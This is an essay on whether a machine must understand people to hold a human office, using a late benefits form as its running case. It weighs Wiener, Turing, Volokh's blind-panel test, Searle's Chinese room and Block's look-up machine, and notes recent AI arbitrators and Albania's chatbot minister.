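# Must a machine understand people to hold a human office, and how could anyone tell?

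## The question, and what understanding could mean

An office is a social role with power over other people's affairs. Judges, benefits officers, arbitrators and government ministers all hold one. Much of the work is ordinary. Suppose that benefits claimants have thirty days to return a form, and that an officer may accept a late one if there was good cause. One claimant's form arrives on day forty-two, and she explains in a note that her father was dying that month and that she left her post unopened. The officer has to decide whether that was good cause.

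The officer can settle some questions from records, such as the postmark and the hospital's dates. The rest depend on how things looked to the claimant. Did she know the letter was in the pile? If she did, was she putting off bad news, or had she forgotten about benefits altogether? Does a month at a deathbed excuse her silence if she found time that month to renew her car insurance? A person's perspective is how their situation looks to them (what they know, want, fear and value, and what counts as a reason for them). An officer who misjudges it may take rent money from someone who did nothing wrong, or believe someone who lied convincingly.

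Computer programs can now do much of this work. A large language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then train to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. Given the claimant's note and the regulations, it can write a decision and the reasons for it in seconds, one word fragment at a time.

Whether such a program could properly have the officer's job is really three questions:

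1. Does the office need understanding? That depends on what the job is for and what the state owes to claimants, and somebody could answer it without ever mentioning machines.
2. Does the machine have understanding?
3. What would show that it has?

People who argue about this often answer one of the three questions and think they have answered another. Someone who shows that a program agrees with experienced officers nine times in ten still has to show that agreement is what the office requires. The objection that voters cannot remove a program is a reason against machine officials, but it would apply even if the program understood everybody perfectly.

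### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

The public argument is older than the programs. On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed an article on the prospect of a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic. Dubarle was writing about *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the article among the very first responses to the book in the general press. *Cybernetics* had been on sale for about two months, and hardly any machines existed that would now count as computers.

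Dubarle began modestly, with a list of machines that engineers had built or might soon build. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to such technology, reprints his full text. One machine on the list would run a postal-cheque office and deal with every situation that came up there; a machine to manage a bank seemed to him only a little further off. All of them collect data and work through a set problem until they reach a solution, which may be a piece of knowledge or a decision. He then turned to the state, where a machine might gather information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out the most probable course of events. A larger apparatus might cover all political decisions and make up for the evident shortcomings of politicians and their institutions.

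He argued that such a machine was possible. Human affairs allow only probable predictions, so the machine would have to reason in probabilities. The calculators of the day did not do this, but anti-aircraft predictors did, estimating where a pilot who knew he was under fire would most likely be a moment later. Chess machines suggested that a program could also find the most favourable move, within limits. Governing resembles a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, though one with many players and incomplete rules. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It would leave everyone else a choice of "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation", and would need no violence from outside the game to impose that choice.

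Dubarle then noted that the rules of the human game change over time, partly because the players react to what has just happened to them. His example was the failure of the Gallup poll in the American election of 1948. This makes prediction difficult, and he could see only two ways to make it stable. Either most players remain unaware of what is going on, and skilled players exploit this and perhaps keep them unaware, or the players have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a few privileged leaders. He feared a world state in which a "statistical happiness of the masses" would require deliberate injustice, and he suggested that the cyberneticians recruit some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. By 1950 he was calmer, and wrote in the review *Esprit*, as Triclot relates, that the resources for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there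 was time to think about it.

Knowing how people behave on average may be enough to forecast the price of bread, but it is a poor way to judge a missed deadline, because officials have a good-cause exception precisely for people whom the general rule treats badly. An officer could know how often bereaved claimants return forms late and still have no idea why a particular claimant didn't open the envelope.

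Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the article at length and answered it. (The wording here follows the revised edition of 1954.) He thought the governing machine was far too crude to seize power, and that the danger came from people. One person or group might use such machines to tighten their control over everyone else, or political leaders might govern by techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. A weakness of the machine had protected people so far, because it could not yet take account of the vast range of ways in which a human situation may turn out. It could dominate only a society whose members no longer differed from one another. Wiener was describing the machines of his own time, so applying his reassurance to present ones requires fresh evidence.

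Wiener's best-known warning is about machines that carry out orders to the letter. He thought Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", a grasp of what their purposes ought to be. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds (the sum in Wiener's telling) and receives it from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded", and that people should not let it decide their conduct until they have examined the laws of its action and found the principles acceptable. In the benefits office, such a machine counts to forty-two, compares the result with thirty and refuses the claim as instructed, though the people who wrote the rule would be appalled.

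Wiener said this only of machines that cannot learn. He compared machines that can learn to the djinnee that a fisherman lets out of a bottle, and said that nothing obliges such a machine to decide as people would have decided, or in a way they could accept. Language models are machines of this second kind. A model that has learned from thousands of past decisions might handle a dying father with perfect tact, but it might also have learned to favor claimants who write neat letters. Wiener held that people who hand a decision to either kind of machine remain responsible for the result.

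He extended the point to organisations made of people. He thought a bureau that uses its staff as cogs is a machine of flesh and blood, and no less dangerous for that. This complicates any comparison between machine and human officials. A tired officer who works through a checklist and never reads the note fails the claimant in the same way as the literal program, so having a human at the desk does not guarantee that anyone has understood her.

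### Turing's game and theory of mind

Neither man offered a way of finding out what a machine understands. The British mathematician Alan Turing came closer in 1950 with *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the words "machine" and "think" were too unclear for a useful debate on whether machines can think, so he proposed replacing that question with one about an imitation game. In the first version, an interrogator in a separate room puts questions to a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and gets written answers. The interrogator must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong decision, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The test does not examine what happens inside the machine.

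The game is a rather indirect test for the benefits office. A machine does well in it by passing for a human being in conversation, which language models have since managed in some versions. An officer, however, has to make sense of somebody else's conduct. This takes what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to use that to predict or explain what they do. An officer uses it to conclude that the claimant was late by honest mistake, because she thought the thirty days ran from the day she opened the letter.

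If a machine reaches the same conclusion, and reliably reaches others like it, people can still dispute whether this reliability *is* understanding or only a sign of it.

### A system, a target and two accounts

That distinction is central to the framework in *Machine understanding* (2026), by Huili Chen, Stephen Grimm, Olga Russakovsky and Tania Lombrozo, who come from cognitive science, philosophy, computer science and psychology. They want people who disagree about what machines understand to be able to say what they disagree about, and they do not argue for one theory. They start from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. The philosopher James Woodward makes this more definite by saying that someone who understands can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, they could say whether the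 claimant would have sent the form if the letter had come a month earlier.

Every claim about understanding, they propose, should take the form "S understands T", with the system S and the target T spelled out. They distinguish four levels at which one can specify a system:

- a base system, meaning a general technique, such as language models as a class;
- a trained system, meaning one particular finished model;
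- an embedded system, which is a trained model with resources to draw on while it works, such as the internet or a person's instructions;
- a distributed system, in which the model and its resources, perhaps including a human being, count as one unit, and the understanding need not reside in any single part.

These levels matter for offices because a model on its own, the same model with access to the claimant's file, and the model together with the caseworker who signs its drafts are three different candidates for the job. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. What the program understands matters too. It may understand the regulations on late forms thoroughly but understand very little about grief, and "it understands benefits cases" does not distinguish the two.

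To separate what understanding is from what merely indicates it, Chen and colleagues describe two imaginary programs that predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a stored list of observations: for one second, this distance; for two seconds, that one. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics,

d = ½ × g × t²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, that gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula leaves out air friction, so EQUATION is sometimes slightly off where LOOK-UP, which holds real measurements, is right. On a certain test LOOK-UP answers correctly for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. Which of the two understands falling objects better?

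A scientist whom the paper calls Dr Benchmark thinks that a test score at least partly constitutes understanding, so she prefers LOOK-UP. Her colleague Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION because of its internal workings. They agree on every fact about the programs but disagree about what understanding is, and more testing of the same kind would not settle that disagreement.

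Dr Decode holds a *model-based* account, on which understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation of how things depend on one another. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only instances of it. On this account the verdict for EQUATION would stand even if the two programs had identical scores. But it is hard to find out what a system has inside. Chen and colleagues cite research that found traces of the state of the board and the rules of play inside a language model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They contrast that model with a system that predicted taxi routes well, although the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. Techniques for reading such internal models can be unreliable. There is also a problem of principle, because a person whose brain somehow encoded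 Newton's law, but who constantly misapplied it, would hardly get credit for understanding it.

On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what a system can do across a suitable range of cases. If that range includes new inputs, this account also favours EQUATION. For a time of two and a half seconds, which is not in LOOK-UP's list, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Researchers who use benchmarks normally want to credit a system with an ability that extends beyond the test items, so they have reason to count new inputs. LOOK-UP's seven-point lead puts it ahead only if the range stops at the entries in its list, and only for someone who identifies understanding with the score on that one test.

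The ability-based account has its own difficulty, which is deciding how far to generalize from a finite set of successes. EQUATION does well in a vacuum, but that doesn't settle whether it understands falling objects in general or only compact ones, which air hardly affects. Scores can also mislead, especially once developers have tuned a system to a particular test. Philosophers have long worried that a system might give right answers without understanding anything, and John Searle and Ned Block gave this worry its best-known forms.

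A LOOK-UP for the benefits office would list excuses with a verdict for each, such as "accept" for a week in hospital and "refuse" for a holiday. It might do very well for years, since most excuses are familiar, but it would fail with the first claimant whose notice went only to an app on a stolen phone. An EQUATION for the same office would have to represent what an excuse depends on, including what the claimant knew, what she could have done about it, and what she would have had to give up to do it. The analogy with falling objects is weaker here, because they obey a law that fits on one line and nobody has written down the law of good excuses. That makes it much harder to say what to look for inside a machine official, and harder to say which new cases would fairly test its ability.

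Two further requirements can be added to either account. One is that the system must have the right causal history, meaning that it acquired its model or ability through the right sort of contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. The program has never met another person, Alex B., who resembles Alex so closely that talking to Alex B. instead would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone inclined to say that the program understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, since the program's internal state and behaviour are the same in both cases. History separates LOOK-UP from EQUATION less clearly. If the entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, it has a direct connection to real falling objects, though perhaps only to a narrow target. EQUATION could have a broader target, such as gravity,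 if it is ultimately based on real measurements.

The other requirement is felt experience. The paper quotes the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word but has not had the experience. This requirement does not readily settle the case of the two programs. The four authors also find a weaker reading plausible: someone may have to live through love to form an adequate idea of it, but the understanding lies in the idea, not the feeling. If that is right, a machine that acquired the idea by another route would lack nothing essential. Whether another route exists is a further question, and there is no accepted way of measuring experience to help answer it.

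### When the target is a person

Chen and colleagues allow that understanding a person may involve a different notion of understanding from understanding a programming language, and the two extra requirements look strongest when applied to people. Understanding someone seems to involve reconstructing their point of view from within and dealing with it on its own terms. Their example is grief, which the claimant with the unopened post is also going through. It is plausible that truly understanding a grieving person requires putting oneself in their place, and that this takes some sense of what grief feels like.

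They also suggest that the right account depends on what people want the machine for. For a tool, performance may matter most, which favours an ability-based account. With a social partner such as a therapist, a teacher or a companion, people may care about being understood, so history and experience plausibly count for more. They don't place officials in either group, and it is not obvious where officials belong. The state uses a benefits officer to sort good claims from bad ones, but the officer is also the person a claimant has explained herself to. Much of the disagreement over machine officials seems to come from giving more weight to one of these roles than the other.

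### Offices that machines hold or share

So far, machines mostly share offices with people, and their titles are grander than their powers. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. The system drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it. Courts have used AI less formally. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI tools on faulty rulings that the judges then withdrew. In Albania, Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella, a chatbot on the public-services portal, a minister with a part in public procurement, in the cabinet that parliament approved in September 2025. A year later, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), its role in tenders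 was still unclear and officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications. Nobody had named a person legally responsible for its decisions, and the opposition had taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors had charged the head of the agency that runs Diella in a case about rigged tenders, though there was no sign that anyone had misused the program itself. The procurement work planned for AI is clerical. Under the plans in *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business. A video message in Diella's name, reproduced in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, puts its current work at about 20,000 interactions a day and is mostly about helping citizens obtain documents. Rama himself told the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September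 2026, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports, that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision with public effect must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and the name of someone who can answer for it.

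## The view that doing the job well is enough

Rama's condition concerns who answers for a decision, and a government could meet it with a program that decides badly. On another view, the quality of the decisions is what counts, so a program that handles late forms as well as the officers do is fit for their job.

People reach this view in two ways. Some think that doing the work well, over enough cases, is the only evidence we ever have that anyone understands. Others think the office requires only good decisions, so it doesn't matter whether the machine understands.

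### Other minds

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, in its most extreme form, this view means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of people. A can believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse, and neither can check. Rather than argue about this forever, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

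To be consistent, anyone who credits a colleague with understanding because of what she says and does has to explain why the same words and conduct from a machine would be no evidence of it. Turing expected most people who shared Jefferson's objection to drop it rather than accept solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind except one's own.

Turing added that teachers already use a version of his game, without the human rival, in oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his sample examination, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's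 day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the candidate answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain answers like these.

An examiner could question a candidate for the benefits office in the same way, asking whether the excuse would still hold if the claimant had opened the letter and put it back on the pile, or if her sister had been dealing with the post. A recruit who answered twenty such questions sensibly would convince most people that she knew what a good excuse was.

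The argument has a gap, though, because people don't credit one another with understanding on behaviour alone. They also know that other people have similar brains and upbringings, and the recruit's good answers add to that evidence. So Turing has a strong reply to the claim that no behaviour could ever count, but a weaker one to the claim that a machine's behaviour counts for less. Ned Block's objection that a large enough look-up table could pass any such examination is one version of this second claim. In *The Annotation Game*, Harnad (2008) objects that Turing's substitute question rests on an equivocation, since thinking is an internal state, whereas anyone can observe what a machine does. That objection is serious in the philosophy of mind, but it might not matter to an employer who only wanted to know what the candidate can do.

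### Treating a machine as a believer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and said what having a belief amounts to. He started from three ways of predicting what something will do:

- The physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does in foreseeing what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- The design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. People know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery.
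- The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

Officers take the intentional stance towards claimants all the time. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit people with every truth that matters to their interests and that their experience has made available to them. Someone who was present and awake while a friend loaded a gun will have trouble convincing anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. A claimant who had read the letter would have similar trouble denying that she knew what it said, but this claimant hadn't opened it. To credit someone with a false belief, an officer has to explain how she came to hold it, and the explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. If she thought that the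 thirty days ran from the day she opened the letter, perhaps a neighbour who is usually right about such things told her so.

Dennett held that the same strategy settles whether a machine has beliefs. Anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in great quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Whether the strategy works on something is an objective fact, although only those who use the strategy can discover it. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he compares an ordinary person's predictions with those of a Martian who charts the physical paths by which events come about. Anyone who lacked the intentional strategy would marvel that the person's prediction came true. The pattern that the person relies on still exists, and it persists through a great deal of physical variation.

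On this approach, whether the program in the benefits office understands claimants depends on how best to predict its decisions. If the best way to predict its decision on an unfamiliar excuse is to ask what a fair-minded officer would make of what the claimant knew and what else she could have done, there is good reason to describe the program as working from those things. That reason is missing if counting the spelling mistakes in her note predicts the decision better.

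One objection is that Dennett attributes beliefs too freely. He applies the strategy to thermostats, which turn off the boiler when they "believe" that the room is warm enough, and even to lightning. The objection is partly right, because these cases show that having a belief in his sense can amount to very little. But predicting a thermostat takes only about one belief and one desire, and nobody could predict a good benefits officer with so few.

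### A blind test for judges

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, makes the fullest case for machine judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), and his case doesn't depend on a theory of understanding. He prefers not to say that software "understands" a document, and he suggests replacing "intelligent" with "effective". AI legal analysis was in its infancy when he wrote, so he offered a thought experiment about a program that might never exist. A court or a benefits office could now run the test he described on language models.

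Volokh requires the machine to write opinions. Human judges often rule in a single line, and people accept this because they trust the judge's character or oath, or because courts are too busy to write more. A machine has no character for people to trust, so its written justification must be enough on its own to persuade them to accept the ruling.

The opinions then go through what he calls the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in the American folk song who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average performers do the same ten tasks. A panel of perhaps ten experts (retired judges, if the job is judging) assesses the results without knowing which came from the machine. The program can make mistakes, as people do, and still pass if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. That person would be an experienced appellate judge for a seat on the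 Supreme Court, or an ordinary officer for a desk in the benefits office.

On this view, how the program arrives at its opinions is irrelevant. Volokh imagines a Judge Hal, who applies legal rules that programmers have given him, and a Judge Robby, who generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. The job should go to whichever one writes opinions that the panel finds more faithful to the law. Dr Decode would want to look inside both programs before appointing either.

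The panel's criterion is persuasion, which Volokh expects to be his most controversial claim. Lawyers disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and a single lawyer often finds several answers defensible, so the panel can't grade opinions against a set of correct answers. Its members can still say whether an opinion led them to agree with its result. Volokh requires actual agreement because people often admire the craft of an opinion they reject. Somebody who keeps agreeing that a judge got the law right can hardly say that the judge is bad at judging.

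This criterion also shows how to turn a program that argues into one that decides. Let R be the set of possible results in a case, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the program can write for a result r, and P the persuasiveness of an opinion to a given audience. The program chooses

the r in R for which P(M(r)) is greatest,

and issues M(r) as its opinion. With the late form there are two possible results. If the program rates its best opinion for accepting the form at 0.7 and its best opinion for refusing it at 0.5 (invented figures), it accepts the form.

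Volokh proposes a different test for questions of fact, because a persuasive opinion can still be wrong about what happened, such as whether a claimant saw a letter. He would give the program and some experienced judges the same recorded testimony and documents, from cases where the testers are confident of the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later. He would then compare how often the program and the judges got the facts right. He concedes that such cases are not quite typical, since in many real disputes no one ever learns the truth for certain.

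He would have a program start by drafting opinions for human judges. It would decide cases alone only if the judges almost never had to correct its drafts and it had also passed the blind test. Law firms do something similar when they make an associate a partner and stop checking every brief. Businesses could agree to try machine arbitrators long before anyone forced one on a criminal defendant. He thinks letting a program serve as an American federal judge would take a constitutional amendment.

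Volokh argues that the panel can select for compassion. If the evaluators pick the opinions they find wisest and most compassionate, and the machine wins, then it delivers compassionate judgments. The claimant with the unopened post keeps her rent money whether or not anyone would call the machine a compassionate judge.

### Reasons that support the decision

Volokh says the machine's written opinion should give reasons that support its decision. He deliberately doesn't ask the machine to explain why it reached that decision, partly because a true explanation might be useless. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of learned numerical settings, may get from the case file to the verdict by calculations that mean nothing to a reader. He also thinks human judges are no better placed, since they often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness and not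 another. They have a reaction, and then they write an explanation that they hope will persuade.

This view has some merit. A reader can check whether the regulation says what the opinion claims, whether the facts are in the file, and whether the conclusion follows. A mathematician checks a proof in much the same way, regardless of how its author came up with it.

However, this method catches only errors that appear in the written opinion. If the program refused a claim because of the claimant's postcode but wrote a flawless paragraph about her renewed car insurance, nobody reading the opinion would find anything wrong. Volokh's remedy is to give the program the same facts again with the person's characteristics changed, clearing its memory between cases, which is impossible with a human judge. This would expose the postcode's influence if a tester thought to vary it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who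 argues against AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), doesn't think supporting reasons are enough.

### What 104 wins out of 200 would show

Passing means doing at least as well as the average performer, but a panel's votes can only estimate that. Suppose a benefits office randomly selects 200 past cases of late forms. The machine writes an opinion on each case, and so does an officer chosen by lot. For each case, a panel member reads both opinions without knowing which is which and chooses the more persuasive one. The panel prefers the machine's opinion in 104 cases.

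That is 52%, slightly better than an even split. Another 200 cases would have given a slightly different figure, and the usual way to allow for this is a 95% confidence interval:

0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) = 0.52 ± 0.07,

or about 45% to 59%. (If the office repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals it calculated would contain the share that the machine would win in an endless supply of similar cases.) An even split lies inside the interval, so the office can't claim that either side writes better opinions. It might announce that it found no difference.

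The public would learn very little from that announcement. Suppose the office had compared only 20 pairs of opinions and the machine had won 10. The same formula gives an interval from about 28% to 72%. The office could again say that it found no difference, although the machine might be losing seven times in ten. A smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference, and an office that has already bought the software benefits from finding none.

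To show that the machine and the officers are equivalent, the office has to decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate, and the test then has to rule out anything larger. If the office will tolerate ten points either side of an even split, the whole interval must lie between 40% and 60%. The interval from 200 cases does, so on these figures the office has shown equivalence within ten points. The interval from 20 cases extends well outside that range. Volokh asks only that the machine be at least as good as the average human, so he could look only at the lower limit, but he would still need to say how far below an even split is acceptable. A machine at the lower edge of the ten-point margin would lose six comparisons in ten, and someone has to decide whether that is good enough, because the test can't determine it.

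The arithmetic also assumes 200 separate cases. If ten panel members each vote on the same twenty cases, the 200 votes give much less information, because the members will often agree. The share of wins also doesn't show how bad the losses were. Volokh similarly argues that a courtroom interpreter's error rate of 10% is much worse if the errors turn "I didn't do it" into "I did it".

### How a panel could be wrong

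The test assumes that the panel prefers good decisions, but the panel may prefer good writing. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting professional persuaders. Human judges who write well also have this advantage, and an office could have an editor put all the opinions into the same plain style. These are decent replies about the writing, but Volokh's machine also picks whichever *result* it can defend most persuasively, so the panel's taste could affect who gets paid. An opinion refusing the late form only needs to quote the thirty-day rule, while an opinion accepting it has to explain messy facts about a deathbed and car insurance. If panels like tidy opinions, a machine built to persuade them will refuse too often.

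The panel may also share the machine's mistakes. Suppose that for thirty years the office has been too hard on claimants who say they were too depressed to open their post. A model that learned from those decisions will be too hard on them as well, and the retired officers on the panel, who made some of the decisions, will find its opinions sensible. Volokh admits that evaluators have hidden biases, and that when an opinion rests on predictions about how a legal rule will work out, a win may only reflect the evaluators' poor foresight. His defence is that the people who choose human judges have the same failings. That is true, so the machine's selection is no worse in this respect. The consequences may be worse, though, because one program could decide every case in a jurisdiction, whereas human officers differ at least a little in their prejudices. Volokh recognises the problem of scale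 and suggests using several separately designed programs that vote on questions of fact, but this would help less if they had all learned from the same decisions.

A machine could also do well with the panel and still fail in strange cases, including kinds the panel never sees. If one late form in fifty has a strange story behind it, 200 random cases will include about four. The machine could lose all four, and its overall share would fall by at most two points. Volokh wants both hard and easy cases in his test of fact-finding, and testers can add strange ones on purpose, but only of kinds they have thought of. Volokh grants that people have some idea of how human judges go wrong, and that they don't expect a set of magic words to make a judge rule for whoever uses them. He finds this at least conceivable with a machine, though he doesn't claim to know how likely it is. He considers it a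 major concern but doesn't think it rules out machine judges altogether.

Volokh's best reply to these worries is that human judges get the job without comparable testing. Governments appoint them for their experience, the prestige of their law schools and firms, their politics, and the quality of their past opinions. Volokh calls the credentials weak proxies for judicial quality "at best". Nobody makes candidates decide 200 cases in a blind comparison with their colleagues. He thinks such a test might be better, but that convention forbids it and many people would find it dispiriting. If an interview and a training course can be enough to give a new benefits officer power over other people's rent, it seems odd to reject a program with a far longer record of tested decisions.

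The best answer to Volokh draws on the gap in Turing's argument. Employers learn a lot from an interview because they already know a great deal about people. Someone who talks sensibly about bereavement for half an hour is unlikely to start refusing claims because the notes are in an unfamiliar typeface. Two hundred good opinions from a program don't give the same assurance, so identical results may be weaker evidence about the program than about the officer. Still, this is a reason to test programs harder than people, and a program can take the test ten thousand times. How much testing would make up the difference depends on how strangely programs fail, and nobody can work that out by reasoning alone.

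## The view that decisions must rest on reasons

Some people think an official owes people a decision made for reasons, and they don't believe the program in the benefits office has any. They would refuse to let it decide whether the claimant keeps her rent money even if it had matched the best officers on a million late forms and would always match them. More testing would not satisfy them, because they would already accept that its answers were right.

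### Word frequencies and Chinese

The British philosopher Peter Winch drew the distinction behind this view in *The Idea of a Social Science*, his 1958 book on how studying people differs from natural science. He was answering the sociologist Max Weber, who wanted to check interpretations of people's actions against statistics on their behavior. Winch replied that someone who takes a tribe's magic rites for bungled science needs a better interpretation, and that statistics on what the tribe is likely to do next won't correct the mistake.

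Winch, using Chinese as his example, argued that understanding the language means grasping the point of what people say, not simply knowing how probable the various words are. A person could know all the probabilities without realising that he was dealing with a language.

He also held that following a rule is more than behaving regularly, because someone who follows a rule can make a mistake. If officers accept 94% of late forms from bereaved claimants, a refusal is unusual, but the figure can't show whether it is wrong, or whether the whole office has been too soft or too harsh for years. To judge either, an officer has to know what the good-cause exception is for.

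The example fits language models because developers start by training them to estimate which words come next. But Winch was describing a person who has only the probabilities. A program might need much more than a table of frequencies to predict the next word of a bereaved claimant's letter well, and his remark leaves open what else it would learn by learning to do so.

### Searle's room

The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, also used Chinese, but his target was the computer itself. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a person would answer that he didn't, and so would the program, because it had information about restaurants.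 Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He becomes so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything the computer does when it runs the program, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the story either. In the same way, he could decide late-form cases for Chinese claimants without knowing that a claimant's father had died.

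The *systems reply* is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle's answer was to let the man memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The man then contains the whole system but still understands no Chinese. If defenders say that a second subsystem in him does, Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He thought the only ground for crediting the Chinese subsystem with more was that its answers were good, and whether good answers show understanding was the point in dispute.

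This answer is weaker than it looks. A man could follow by hand a chess program written entirely in numbers and play a strong game without knowing that it was chess. Something in the procedure would keep track of the queen, even though he didn't. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like chess in this respect, and Searle's confidence that it isn't comes mostly from his intuition about the room. A language model with a hundred billion numerical settings needs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions for each fragment of a word. At one a second, the man would need more than six thousand years to produce the first fragment. That doesn't refute Searle, but his intuition may be a poor guide to large programs, because hardly anyone has reliable intuitions about such a process.

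According to the *robot reply*, the program doesn't understand because it lacks contact with the world, so its makers should put it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle first answered that this gives up the claim he was attacking, that running the right program is enough by itself. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before. Conceding that a program is not enough by itself does not weaken the case for using one in the benefits office, because nobody proposes to employ it there by itself. It would have the claimant's file, her letters and the power to stop her payments.

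Searle thought that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He allowed that people would be right to credit a robot that behaved just like them with a mind, until they found out that a man shuffling symbols was producing the behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he was arguing against functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not the material that plays the role. If he is right, running the right program isn't enough for a machine to understand claimants. Someone who thinks the office requires only good decisions could agree and still appoint a machine that doesn't understand them.

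### Block's machine and a count

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block described a machine with much simpler internal workings. He wanted to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, a large team goes through them all and records on tape those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the hour.

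The machine would pass any one-hour conversational test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

Could a language model be a machine of this kind? A rough count shows that it couldn't. Take a short conversation of ten turns, each of twenty words, from a vocabulary of a thousand words. There are

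1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible turns, and (10⁶⁰)¹⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰ possible conversations.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The figure of 10⁶⁰⁰ is too high, because most of those conversations are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many for the machine to store. Block considers an estimate that 10¹⁵ twenty-word sentences make sense, which gives 10¹⁵⁰ conversations of ten turns. (For an hour's talk of a hundred sentences, he gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰.) He also describes a smaller design that stores a single reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's five turns multiply the number of conversations. That reduces the total to 10⁷⁵, which is still more than the number of atoms in the Milky Way.

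So no real machine converses freely by looking up whole conversations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes look-up tables as "unproductive" because they return only what somebody has put in. A program that replies sensibly to a letter unlike any before it must work out its reply.

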